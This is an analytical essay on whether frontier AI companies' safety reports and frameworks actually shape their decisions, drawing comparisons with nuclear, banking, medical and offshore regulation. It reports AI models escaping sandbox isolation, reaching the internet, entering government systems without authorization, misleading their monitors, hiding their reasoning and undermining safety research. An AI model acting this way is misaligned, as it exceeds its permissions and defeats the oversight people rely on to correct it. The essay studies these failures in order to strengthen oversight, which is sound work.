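Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep at least the ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. Protection against theft by states is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also no longer promises that, when a model can do the work of a junior researcher, the company will write a full case that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

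The Frontier Safety Roadmap is one of two kinds of document that take over part of the old policy's role. It lists goals for security, safeguards, alignment and public policy. One is to start ambitious research projects aimed at unprecedented levels of security. None of the goals is a hard commitment, but Anthropic says that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it. This is the kind of aspirational talk that Christensen and his co-authors defended, though its goals are more specific than most. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to keep staff working towards the goals. The risk is that the company will choose goals it would have reached anyway.

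The risk reports are due every three to six months and cover all of Anthropic's public models, as well as any internal models that could pose significantly greater risks. Besides the overall judgement, each report has to estimate how much Anthropic's models add to existing risk. Staff with ordinary clearance can read the unredacted text, so people who know the models can object to a conclusion they think is wrong.

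Karnofsky argues that these reports will be more honest because an unwelcome finding no longer triggers a pause. That is plausible, and evidence from the German banks supports it, since their estimates were much better when no capital depended on them. But the finding also has much less effect. Anthropic could report that the risk is high and release the model anyway, and Williams and Freund expect such a report to cause far less reaction than a pause would. If nobody outside the company reacted either, the report would still be ceremonial, even though it was candid.

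Developers still face some pressure over what they disclose, because a report that a model is dangerous could frighten customers, attract regulators or be used in a lawsuit. If legislators later attach penalties to these reports, the old incentive to find nothing will return.

Some consequences remain. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the existing risk, the risk report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in choosing the board. An outsider checks each year whether the company has followed its main procedures. Independent review of a risk report is compulsory only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted. The company therefore still mostly sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

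Williams and Freund suggest some additions that would be easy to make, including minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals and board approval for any model above a certain capability level. Board approval is a promising compromise because it would give a dangerous finding a definite consequence, but not one so burdensome that testers feel pressure to avoid the finding. An independent review triggered by the same finding would do more, as long as the company did not pay the reviewer.

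### The new documents in use

Anthropic published its first risk report and roadmap along with the policy. Karnofsky thinks they are good, but he helped design the system. He also said an external review of the first report was under way, although the policy did not yet require one. The company's later promise to embed outside evaluators goes further towards filling the gap that GovAI identified. Both steps are voluntary, and the company could have taken them under the old policy too.

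The 2026 break-ins by Claude models provide a harder test of Anthropic's risk reports than whether they were published on schedule. Readers can compare the last report before Anthropic discovered the break-ins with the first one after. If the earlier report identified weak isolation as a problem, the company had found the danger, and the question is why it didn't fix it in time. If the report expressed confidence in the isolation, that assessment was wrong, and the later report should explain what the testers missed and which other conclusions relied on the same evidence.

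The roadmap needs a similar comparison between editions. Anthropic says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it could not carry it out, but it may change goals as its understanding of the risks improves. An outsider can tell which of these reasons led to a change only if the company keeps the old goal visible, says when it began to doubt that goal, and shows what its staff are doing instead.

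## Warning signs in frontier AI safety reports

Six signs, all visible without access to a company's private records, suggest that its safety reporting has become ceremonial. Reports appear after the model's release, no finding delays or changes a release, text carries over from one report to the next, thresholds move as models approach them, detail shrinks as models become more capable, and serious problems come to light outside the reports. Careful companies will sometimes show one or two of these signs, so each is only a reason to ask questions.

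### The report appears after the release

One warning sign is a long delay between when people can first use a model and when the company publishes its test results. A late report cannot help a hospital decide whether to adopt the model at launch, and the company probably did not need the report to decide whether to release the model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI.

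The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 models had a published safety result of their own, and only nine of those had one by launch. The companies may have tested other models privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers.

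Reports can be late for good reasons. Outside testers may need more time than the launch schedule allows, and security staff may want to check that a published test does not teach readers to carry out an attack. A company may also release a model gradually, so no single day counts as the launch. These reasons can explain a delay of a few weeks, but not a report that never appears.

Publishing on time is weaker evidence about the leading American companies than it once was. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report by the day of deployment, so an on-time report may show only that the company obeyed the law. OpenAI went a little further with GPT-6 Astra by disclosing before the release, in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), that it had rated the model Critical in cybersecurity. The gap between a model's first use inside the company and the first published results would be more revealing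 than punctuality, but outsiders can rarely date that first use.

### No finding delays or changes a release

An outsider can count the releases that a company postponed, restricted or stopped because of a safety finding. If the count is still zero after many releases, either every model was safe enough or no test result could have changed the company's decisions.

A few releases without a delay are weak evidence that a company's safety tests don't affect its release decisions. Suppose an honest process would delay one model in ten, and that each model's result is independent of the others. A company would then get through five releases without a delay 59% of the time, and through twenty 12% of the time. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that compares 28 cards, lists nine from OpenAI between April 2025 and September 2026. Under the same assumptions, nine releases in a row would go without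 a delay 39% of the time. Companies may also fix problems that tests reveal before they set a release date, so outsiders would see no delay even though the tests mattered.

Some companies' rules make it less likely that a release will be delayed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety, found no procedure at xAI that connects a crossed threshold to a decision about release. xAI's 2025 framework did set a limit on lying, but the company then released a model that exceeded it. The index also found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without senior executives' agreement.

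### The 2026 pauses and the shelved model

Safety findings have led both OpenAI and Anthropic to change their plans. Anthropic, for example, applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks after finding safety risks in Astra, according to *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda, 2026).

OpenAI stopped training again after 20 September, when a model in training used a mistake in the company's network settings to reach the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's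 *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's own account, *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI resumed on 1 October and removed internet access from its frontier model training, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*.

During that pause, OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to Stanciuc's (2026) *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for telling users what work it had done. The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws as FTC opens probe* reports that the company confirmed the decision the day before its annual developer conference.

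Anthropic took similar steps. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises) for several weeks.

The decisions delayed both companies, and they are good evidence that safety findings can affect what these companies do. OpenAI would presumably have released GPT-6.1 Astra in October if it had done well in its tests, so the release decision depended on the results.

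The evidence that published reports played any part is much weaker. An internal alert exposed the September escape, and internal tests stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. At most, a draft system card could have influenced the choice. In the remarks The Citizen quotes, Jain refers to standards for the model's behaviour but does not mention a Preparedness Framework threshold.

That framework probably mattered for the earlier Astra model, because OpenAI required stronger safeguards once it rated the model Critical. The prospect of publication may also have mattered for GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI would have had to include the poor honesty results in a system card or omit them and risk being asked about them. There is no public evidence that this worried anyone at the company.

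Outside pressure is another possible cause. OpenAI shelved the model after the July break-ins and during a dispute with the Australian government over another intrusion. A company under that much scrutiny might hold back a model it would have released a year earlier with the same results.

Readers could learn more from GPT-6.1 Astra's results than from those of most released models, but California requires transparency reports only for deployed models. If OpenAI published Astra's scores and the pass marks, outsiders could check whether the models it did release had met the same standard.

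### Text carries over from one report to the next

BP described very different oil spills in identical words, and an AI company could likewise reuse an old safety argument for a much more capable model. Researchers can measure how much text two reports share with cosine similarity, which compares how often each word appears in them. For a vocabulary of three words, with counts a₁, a₂, a₃ in one report and b₁, b₂, b₃ in the other:

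similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃) / [√(a₁² + a₂² + a₃²) × √(b₁² + b₂² + b₃²)]

The result is 1 if both reports use the words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common.

Suppose the three words are "model", "safe" and "escaped". Last year's report used them 4, 3 and 0 times, and this year's used them 4, 3 and 1 times. The top of the fraction is 16 + 9 + 0 = 25, and the bottom is √25 × √26, or about 25.5, so the cosine similarity is about 0.98. The reports look almost identical by this measure, although only the new one mentions an escape. A low score can also mislead, because every sentence can be reworded without changing the findings.

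Accounting researchers have used measures like this on company reports. *Large-Sample Evidence on Firms' Year-over-Year MD&A Modifications* (Brown and Tucker, 2011) studied the section of American annual reports in which managers explain the company's results. Companies whose business had changed more changed this section more, and share prices moved more when the text had changed more. But over roughly a decade the sections became longer and changed less from year to year, and share prices reacted less to the changes. Brown and Tucker took this as a sign that the sections had become less useful.

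*Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared companies' successive annual and quarterly reports. Buying shares in companies that had barely changed their wording, and betting against those that had changed it most, would have earned up to 1.88% a month, adjusted for standard risk factors. Changes in wording also predicted later profits and bankruptcies, and changes to the risk section were especially informative. Share prices did not react when the reports came out, which suggests most investors had not noticed the changes.

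Text carried over from an earlier safety report is suspicious mainly when something important has changed since then. Brown and Tucker likewise assumed that unchanged text is a bad sign when the business has changed. In *Lazy Prices*, the companies that kept their old wording did better afterwards, so repetition often meant only that nothing had gone wrong. Readers also missed valuable information in the reports, perhaps because so much of the text was familiar, and readers of safety reports could make the same mistake.

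*ES-Trace* (2026) is the closest measurement for AI, though it covers disclosures about the ethical sourcing of code-writing models rather than safety. Only 6.9% of its 638 comparisons between consecutive releases showed a large change in disclosure, but that was nearly five times the rate between models of different sizes from the same release. An auditor who read only the model cards would have missed 19 of 40 distinct changes, including 13 improvements, because developers had documented them elsewhere. A model card may therefore stay the same whether the developer has made progress or been neglectful.

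The safety reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind therefore have no established interpretation, but anyone could produce one. Free Systems lists seven Anthropic cards from April to September 2026. Cards published a few weeks apart ought to share a lot of text, because readers can compare results only if definitions and methods stay the same. The comparison should focus on the passages where the company explains why the model is safe enough to release. If a new model does much better on hacking tests but this explanation has not changed, the company should say why it still holds.

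### Thresholds move as models approach them

One warning sign is that a company loosens a threshold in its safety framework just as a model reaches it. This suggests that crossing the threshold was never going to have consequences. To detect such a change, readers need dated versions of the framework and dated test results.

xAI is the clearest case. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded them, and in August it published a final framework without them, according to Stelling and colleagues. The final version also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test the company's safeguards, and used "may" in several places where the draft had used "would". In xAI's defence, a draft is open to change, and the final version did contain the numerical limit on lying.

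Google DeepMind made some definitions in its framework less exact between versions 2.0 and 3.0. In version 2.0, one threshold was for a model that could substantially speed up AI research, for example by doubling the rate of progress from 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". Google also merged two cyber thresholds with numerical benchmarks into one without any. Months earlier, Google had reported in the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card that the model had reached an early-warning level for one of those two thresholds, though not the threshold itself. The Future of Life Institute does credit Google with extending its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and internal use.

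A company can also keep a threshold but weaken what it promises to do when a model crosses it. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally. According to GovAI, Anthropic argued that the level of risk depends on what every frontier developer does. Anthropic published its reasoning at length, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google.

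OpenAI looked like another example in August 2026, when Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework after Astra had come close to the Critical level in cybersecurity. Two weeks later, however, OpenAI applied the existing threshold and announced that Astra had crossed it. The revision could still make future Critical findings less likely, so readers of the new framework should check whether Astra would count as Critical under it.

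Companies wrote many of these thresholds before anyone knew how to test for them, so some were bound to need correcting. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies publish a log of changes and the reasons for them. A company could also report results under both the old and the new definition for at least one release. Readers could then see whether a model passed only because the definition changed, and would know which change to question.

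### Detail shrinks as capability grows

A reader can look for this sign by applying a fixed checklist, such as STREAM, to successive cards from one company. Word counts are a poor substitute. The GPT-6 Astra card is about 28,000 words long, according to Free Systems, but Brown and Tucker found that a longer text can be less informative.

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the questions later used to test it. Contamination can inflate a score, so readers need those details to interpret it. Anthropic still disclosed more about contamination than OpenAI or Google.

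The researchers were more critical of what the card emphasized. In tests by the UK's AI safety institute, which Anthropic included in the card, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older models to undermine research into its own safety. Anthropic put this result beneath a reassuring headline. Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Anthropic would get credit on a checklist for publishing the result, regardless of where it appeared in the card.

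The average company score on Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) fell by 17 points in a year, to 41 out of 100. But the researchers also changed the indicators and made several of them harder to satisfy, so the fall does not measure how much less the companies disclosed.

Companies have a better excuse for leaving details out of their safety reports as their models improve. A full account of how a weak model failed to hack a server would not help an attacker, but the same account for Astra might. Readers should therefore look at which details companies have dropped. Security is a reason to withhold a working method of attack, but much less of a reason to withhold the pass mark, the number of attempts the model had, or whether outsiders took part in the testing.

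### Serious problems come to light from outside

For each serious problem, outsiders can record who found it, when the people affected heard about it, and whether an earlier safety report had described the weakness. If journalists, victims and regulators keep finding problems that a company's earlier reports didn't mention, the company is either not looking in the right places or not reporting what it sees.

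OpenAI has the longest list of recent incidents. Besides the July break-ins, one of its agents logged in to an Australian government portal of Medicare statistics on 18 June 2026 while researching health spending, then got into three more government systems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*. The harm was limited because the portal held combined statistics and was separate from the systems with individual claims. Australian authorities criticized OpenAI for taking almost three months to report this. OpenAI deserves some credit for since notifying more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, but it broadly reviewed its models' activity only after the attack on Hugging Face.

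In November, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that unreleased models were too dangerous to release. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* summarizes the Axios article, which cited more than two dozen sources. The sources said some internal models had hidden how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

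Anonymous accounts are hard to check, and employees who lose an argument may go to the press even if their company reports candidly. The accounts can be compared with Anthropic's risk reports, which have to cover internal models that could pose significantly greater risks. If the reports describe models that mislead their monitors, the staff were repeating a risk the company had already disclosed. Otherwise, the company should explain whether it disputes the accounts or left the behaviour out.

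A long list of outside discoveries can also be a sign of openness. In October METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, announced finding several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they could hardly have examined without the company's cooperation. The British results on Mythos 5 also came from outsiders, and Anthropic reported them in its own card. A company that gives outsiders no access will have fewer such discoveries, so only those that outsiders made without an invitation or had to publicize themselves should count as warning signs.

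A report also can't be expected to stop an incident in progress. OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through its new monitoring system, and Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. That was more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI knew what had happened when it ran this test, so the system may do worse on a new kind of escape. Still, only an alert of this kind is fast enough to help during an incident. A report can help earlier, by identifying weak isolation as a danger while staff have time to fix it.

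### What the ratings measure

Three organizations have used scattered evidence about AI companies to score them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes the third edition of an annual transparency index. Seven of the 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, prepared their own reports for the researchers to score, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The researchers prepared the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. The table compares this index with the other two ratings.

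| | Stanford CRFM | Future of Life Institute | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they score | Disclosures about one main model per company | Public evidence and survey answers, up to 3 June 2026 | The text of 12 safety frameworks |
| Method | 100 indicators | 37 indicators in six areas; seven experts give grades, with no fixed weights | 65 weighted criteria, each scored from 0 to 100% |
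| Overall result | Average of 41 out of 100; IBM highest | Grades from C+ to F | Scores from 8% to 34%; median 18% |
| Leading companies | Scored on older models, such as o3 and Claude 4 | Anthropic C+, OpenAI C, Google DeepMind C, Meta D+, xAI F | Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, xAI 16% |

All three assessments are partly out of date. Stanford scored models that the companies have since replaced. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, before the company removed its commitment to pause. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence just before the July break-ins, so its grades do not reflect them or the pauses that followed.

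The larger problem is that a company could do well on much of this without letting its reports influence any decision. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best provision any company had written on each subject. A competent lawyer could copy those provisions into a framework in a week, and the score would rise even if nobody at the company did anything differently. The researchers say they assess whether a commitment is present, not whether it is good or whether the company keeps it.

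Companies can also rank differently depending on the evidence used. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind on frameworks, but an older rating by AI Lab Watch, which looked at more than frameworks, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. IBM leads the transparency index but is not among the 12 companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored. It is good for a company to be open about how it built a model, but that is different from having a policy on severe risks.

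The Future of Life Institute comes closest to grading conduct because it also considers safety benchmarks, reported incidents and military work. But it cannot verify what companies tell it and must assume their official reports are truthful, which it acknowledges is a significant limitation. It also campaigns on AI risk, and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could reject that call and still write honest, useful reports.

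The ratings would be harder to satisfy with paperwork if they rewarded things that a company reporting only for show would find hard to do. One is to name a finding and the release it changed, and have an outsider who has seen the records confirm it. Another is to commit to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Stelling and colleagues looked for that commitment in all 12 frameworks, and every company scored zero.

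## Documents that an organization has to work from

A company can more easily neglect a safety report if its staff never need it to do their jobs. The use test for banks is meant to prevent this for a single estimate of risk. American nuclear regulation applies the same idea to a whole document, the safety analysis report, which describes a plant, its operating limits and the calculations that show it is safe. An operator submits the report to get a licence and must then check changes to the plant against it. Even so, at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut, the plant's practice differed from its report for 17 years.

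### Refuelling at Millstone

When Northeast Utilities refuelled Millstone Unit 1, it moved used fuel from the reactor into a pool of water. Used fuel gives off the most heat just after the reactor shuts down, so the pool's cooling system has less heat to remove if the operator waits. The plant's safety analysis report covered two cases. Normally the operator would wait 150 hours and move part of the fuel. In an "abnormal" or "emergency" case it would wait 250 hours and move all of it, with help from a second cooling system.

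The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Notice of Violation and Exercise of Enforcement Discretion* (1999) reports that the plant started moving fuel too early in 11 refuelling outages between 1974 and 1991. In ten of them it moved all the fuel, starting before 250 hours had passed, and in seven of those ten it started before 150 hours. From 1980 staff also connected the second cooling system to the pool without a written procedure.

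The pool never exceeded its temperature limit. But in most of these outages, the fuel gave off more heat than the pool's own heat exchangers were designed to remove, so safety depended on the improvised connection.

Northeast Utilities had a good opportunity to notice the discrepancy in 1988, when it asked the NRC for permission to store more fuel in the pool. It supported the request with calculations for the 150-hour and 250-hour cases and called its assumptions conservative. Nobody who prepared or reviewed the request asked whether the plant waited that long. The calculations were not ceremonial, because the NRC relied on them to make a decision, but they did not describe how the company was running the plant.

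The issue came up in June 1992, and the company reported it to the NRC 16 months later. Its report described a hypothetical early start and left out the dates of at least seven real ones. George Galatis, an engineer at the company, took his concerns to the NRC, and in August 1995 he and a campaign group, We the People, filed a formal petition. They wanted the NRC to refuse the company's request to move all the fuel as its normal practice, according to the NRC (1996).

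The NRC's Inspector General then investigated the agency. In a letter to Senator Joseph Lieberman, the NRC (1995) reported that its regional staff had known that the plant moved all its fuel, but not that this conflicted with the safety analysis report. Sam Gejdenson, a Connecticut congressman, complained in a letter from the U.S. House of Representatives (1996) that inspectors often assumed the practice was allowed because they had seen it at other plants.

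In November 1995 the NRC granted the company's request, less than four months after receiving it. The agency later concluded that moving all the fuel had never been a violation, and it encouraged the practice to reduce risk during shutdowns. The company was at fault for starting early without the analysis to support it, when it could have asked for the change 20 years sooner.

The company kept all three of Millstone's reactors shut for about two years to deal with wider problems, and paid a $2.1 million penalty in 1997 for many violations. Unit 1 never reopened. In 1999 the NRC found that the company had shown "careless disregard" of its requirements over the refuelling, but did not fine it again.

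### How a plant change is checked against the report

Section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations, which dates from 1962, should have caught the early starts. It lets an operator make some changes without permission if it first compares them with the safety analysis report. The current text, in the eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, works roughly as follows for an operator that wants to install a new kind of bearing in a cooling pump.

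1. Staff decide whether the proposal counts as a change. It does if it affects what equipment is designed to do, how operators control it, or an analysis showing that it will work. New bearings count if they could affect the pump's performance, even if the report never mentions bearings.
2. Staff check whether the change would break the technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the licence. If so, the operator needs the NRC's approval.
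3. Staff compare the change with eight criteria. The operator needs approval if the change would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident, the likelihood of an equipment malfunction, or the consequences of either. It also needs approval if the change could cause a new type of accident or a malfunction with a new result, would exceed or alter a limit on the barriers that contain radioactive material, or would depart from the report's methods of analysis.
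4. If none of this applies, the operator can go ahead. It must keep a written evaluation of why it did not need approval and send the NRC a summary at least every two years.

A companion rule requires operators to update the report, so that the next comparison starts from the plant as it now is.

The NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999) explains that without the criterion on methods, an operator might switch to a more lenient calculation, update its report, and later argue that a risky change still meets the revised analysis. An AI company could do the same by loosening a threshold a few months before a new model would have crossed it.

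### Why the rule missed the gap

Section 50.59 depends on somebody recognizing a change. Millstone started moving fuel early in its second refuelling and kept doing it. Nobody had proposed this, so staff never had a proposal to compare with the report. The NRC calls this a "de facto" change.

The company's report was also unreliable. *Millstone Lessons Learned Report, Part 2* (Thompson, 1997), an NRC review of what had gone wrong, relays the company's findings that its report contained errors and omissions and that staff did not fully understand how the plant's licensing and design documents fitted together. The company also found that its administrative process would not have kept the report accurate even if staff had followed it exactly.

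The NRC had seen signs of this elsewhere. In 1992 its staff found that operators' updates usually left out new commitments and were much less detailed than the analyses behind them. The agency had also sought operators for a trial of compiling all of a plant's commitments in one place, but none volunteered. After auditing 14 plants, NRC staff recommended against requiring such compilations because they thought operators could find the documents when needed.

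After Millstone, the NRC told inspectors to read the relevant parts of the safety analysis report before each inspection and check them against the plant. *Final Safety Analysis Report Inspection Results and Planned Improvements* (Taylor, 1996) reported the results of the first three months. Inspectors recorded 219 discrepancies and found at least one at more than 85% of plants. About 85% of the discrepancies were minor, and only about 20 might require a change to a plant. Seven had some potential to increase risk.

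Given these numbers, Millstone's gap seems typical, though the plant ignored it for an unusually long time. A mismatch between report and plant is a poor measure of danger by itself, since most of the 219 were trivial. But eight were serious enough for the NRC to consider its stronger penalties. Seven of these were design problems, and poor use of section 50.59 was a significant cause of all seven. The inspectors only sampled each report, so they probably missed others.

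The NRC also sent teams with outside design engineers to selected plants and required every operator to explain how it knew its plant matched its design. At Millstone, an outside firm examined 22 safety systems and about 300 past changes, according to the NRC (1998).

In 1999 the agency rewrote section 50.59. Under the old wording, an operator needed approval if the probability of an accident "may be increased", which on a strict reading covered almost anything. The new wording allows minimal increases without approval and defines a change more clearly. This gave operators somewhat more freedom, even though the rewrite followed a scandal about operators who had taken too much freedom. The change was sensible, because reviewing trivial changes takes up time that the regulator's staff need for serious ones.

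In July 2026, the NRC proposed loosening the rule again. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that operators could use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase is minimal, and could change some methods of analysis without review if they had an acceptable programme for checking them. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the agency aimed to consider a final version around the end of the year. The German banks that underestimated their borrowers' risk are a reason for caution, since operators would have more control over both the risk estimates and the methods used to produce them.

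### A change rule for AI safeguards

Suppose a system card reports that a filter checks every conversation about dangerous biology, and that testers failed to get around it. Three months later, an engineer wants to exempt a group of business customers because the filter slows their work. Under a rule like section 50.59, the engineer would first have to answer a few fixed questions in writing: whether the exemption would make misuse noticeably more likely, whether it could open a route that testers never tried, and whether it would change the conditions under which the company got its published results. If any answer was yes, someone outside the product team would have to approve the exemption, and the company would publish a summary of such changes every few months.

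No leading developer is known to work under such a rule. Anthropic has had an informal version. Staff who proposed weakening a filter were reminded that the company would have to explain the change in its next report. California requires a new transparency report for a substantially modified model, but a company can weaken the filters around a model without modifying the model itself.

AI companies change their systems far more often than nuclear plants do, so writing an evaluation for every software update would be impractical. The NRC answered the same complaint with the first step of its procedure, which lets staff set aside changes that cannot affect a safety function. A company could automate much of this screening by marking the code and settings that its published safety argument relies on and requiring an evaluation only when someone edits them.

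The vagueness of AI reports is a bigger obstacle. Thompson notes that the rule controls more at newer plants because their safety analysis reports are more detailed. An operator with a less detailed report has less to check a proposed change against. If a system card mentions only "robust safeguards", an engineer can remove almost any safeguard without contradicting it, and a change rule would give the company another reason to be vague. The law would first have to set a minimum level of detail. It would also need an equivalent of the NRC's inspectors, because a change rule alone would not catch a safeguard that never worked as the card described.

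### Fixing the outcome before the result is known

A document can also bind staff if they write it before they know the results. Medical researchers, for example, register a clinical trial by entering its design in a public database before the first patient joins. The entry names the primary outcome, which is the measure they will use to judge whether the treatment works.

Without such a commitment, researchers can measure many things and report whichever turned out well. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to help on any one measure. If researchers look at 20 independent measures, the chance that it appears to help on at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

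The US government opened its public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, and leading medical journals announced in 2004 that they would require registration. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%).

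A difference this large is very unlikely to be chance, but registration may not have caused all of it. The later trials were registered and the earlier ones were not, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have contributed. For example, ordinary treatment for heart disease had improved, which left a new drug less room to help. Researchers may also have already found the most effective drugs. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out a few explanations, such as a drop in comparisons with a placebo, which is easier to beat than another drug. The later trials were no less likely to use one.

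Their best evidence for registration comes from the later group. Twelve of those 25 trials reported a benefit on some measure other than the primary outcome, so researchers who could choose their main measure afterwards might have presented about half of them as successes.

Registering a trial does not stop researchers from switching outcomes. *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu et al., 2009) found that the published primary outcome differed from the registered one in 31% of 147 properly registered trials. Goldacre and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against what the researchers had specified in advance. They wrote to the journals about each of the 58 trials they thought needed a correction, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

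These journals had endorsed guidelines against undeclared switching, and their editors could have made the comparison themselves. The registry made the switches easy to prove, but someone still had to check it, much as NRC inspectors had to open the safety analysis report.

An AI company would do the equivalent by registering its tests before running them on a new model. The entry would list each test, the tools and number of attempts the model will have, and the score that would count as dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic already set thresholds for some of their tests, but neither is known to file a complete plan with an outsider beforehand.

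Drug researchers usually hope to find an effect, while AI companies hope to find no dangerous abilities. If registration worked as well in AI as it seems to in medicine, companies would report more bad results rather than fewer good ones.

Publishing test questions in advance could contaminate the next model's training data, but a company could instead give a sealed copy to a regulator and release the pass marks with the results. Testers also improve their methods as they learn how a model behaves, and a rigid plan might stop them from finding an unexpected danger. Medical researchers face the same problem, and they may add analyses to their plans if they label them as additions.

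Cheating would be harder to prevent than in drug trials. A drug company cannot know the result of a five-year trial before it recruits the patients, but an AI company can run a test in an afternoon, see the score and then register a threshold just above it. The company would have to register the threshold before training ends and disclose its tests of earlier versions of the model. Even then, an outsider would need access to the company's testing logs to confirm that nobody had run the test before the threshold was registered.

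### Checking the equipment that a safety case relies on

In 1988 an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people. After Lord Cullen's inquiry, Britain began to make the operator of each offshore installation write a safety case and have the regulator accept it. The law also requires operators to follow the procedures in the safety case, which makes it a working document, unlike the Nimrod safety case.

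Britain later added a check on the equipment. The operator lists its safety-critical elements, meaning the parts whose failure could cause or contribute substantially to a major accident, or whose purpose is to prevent or limit one. An independent and competent person comments on the list, then examines the equipment under a written scheme. If this verifier has reservations, the operator must record them. If the operator assumes in its safety case that the fire pumps will start within 30 seconds and deliver a certain flow of water, the verifier can have them started and measure both. If a pump takes two minutes to start, the assumption is wrong.

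The operator normally chooses and pays the verifier, which raises the same doubts about independence as any other audit. Verification has not guaranteed good maintenance either. Britain's Health and Safety Executive inspected nearly 100 installations between 2004 and 2007, and in *Key Programme 3* (2007) it reported large differences in their condition, even between installations run by the same company. Nobody has compared similar platforms with and without verifiers, so the case for the scheme rests mostly on the sound argument that a physical test can reveal errors in the safety case that a review of documents often cannot.

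An AI company could list the safeguards its safety argument depends on, such as the filter on dangerous biology, the encryption of model weights and the isolation of its test environments. Each safeguard would have to meet a standard, and an outside verifier would try to defeat it on a schedule. The company would publish the verifier's reservations, leaving out details that would help an attacker. These tests might have caught the weak isolation behind the July 2026 break-ins if they had used a model as capable as the ones that got out.

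Government institutes and private groups already test some companies' safeguards, and METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. But companies mostly decide which safeguards these outsiders see and when. No company is known to have given a verifier a full list of its critical safeguards and required it to test them all.

Unlike a fire pump, which will probably still work a month after it passes a test, a filter that stopped every known attack may fail when someone invents a new one. A verifier's result would therefore need an expiry date, and the company would have to pay for new attempts to break the filter after every major change.

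### Asking whether a system works

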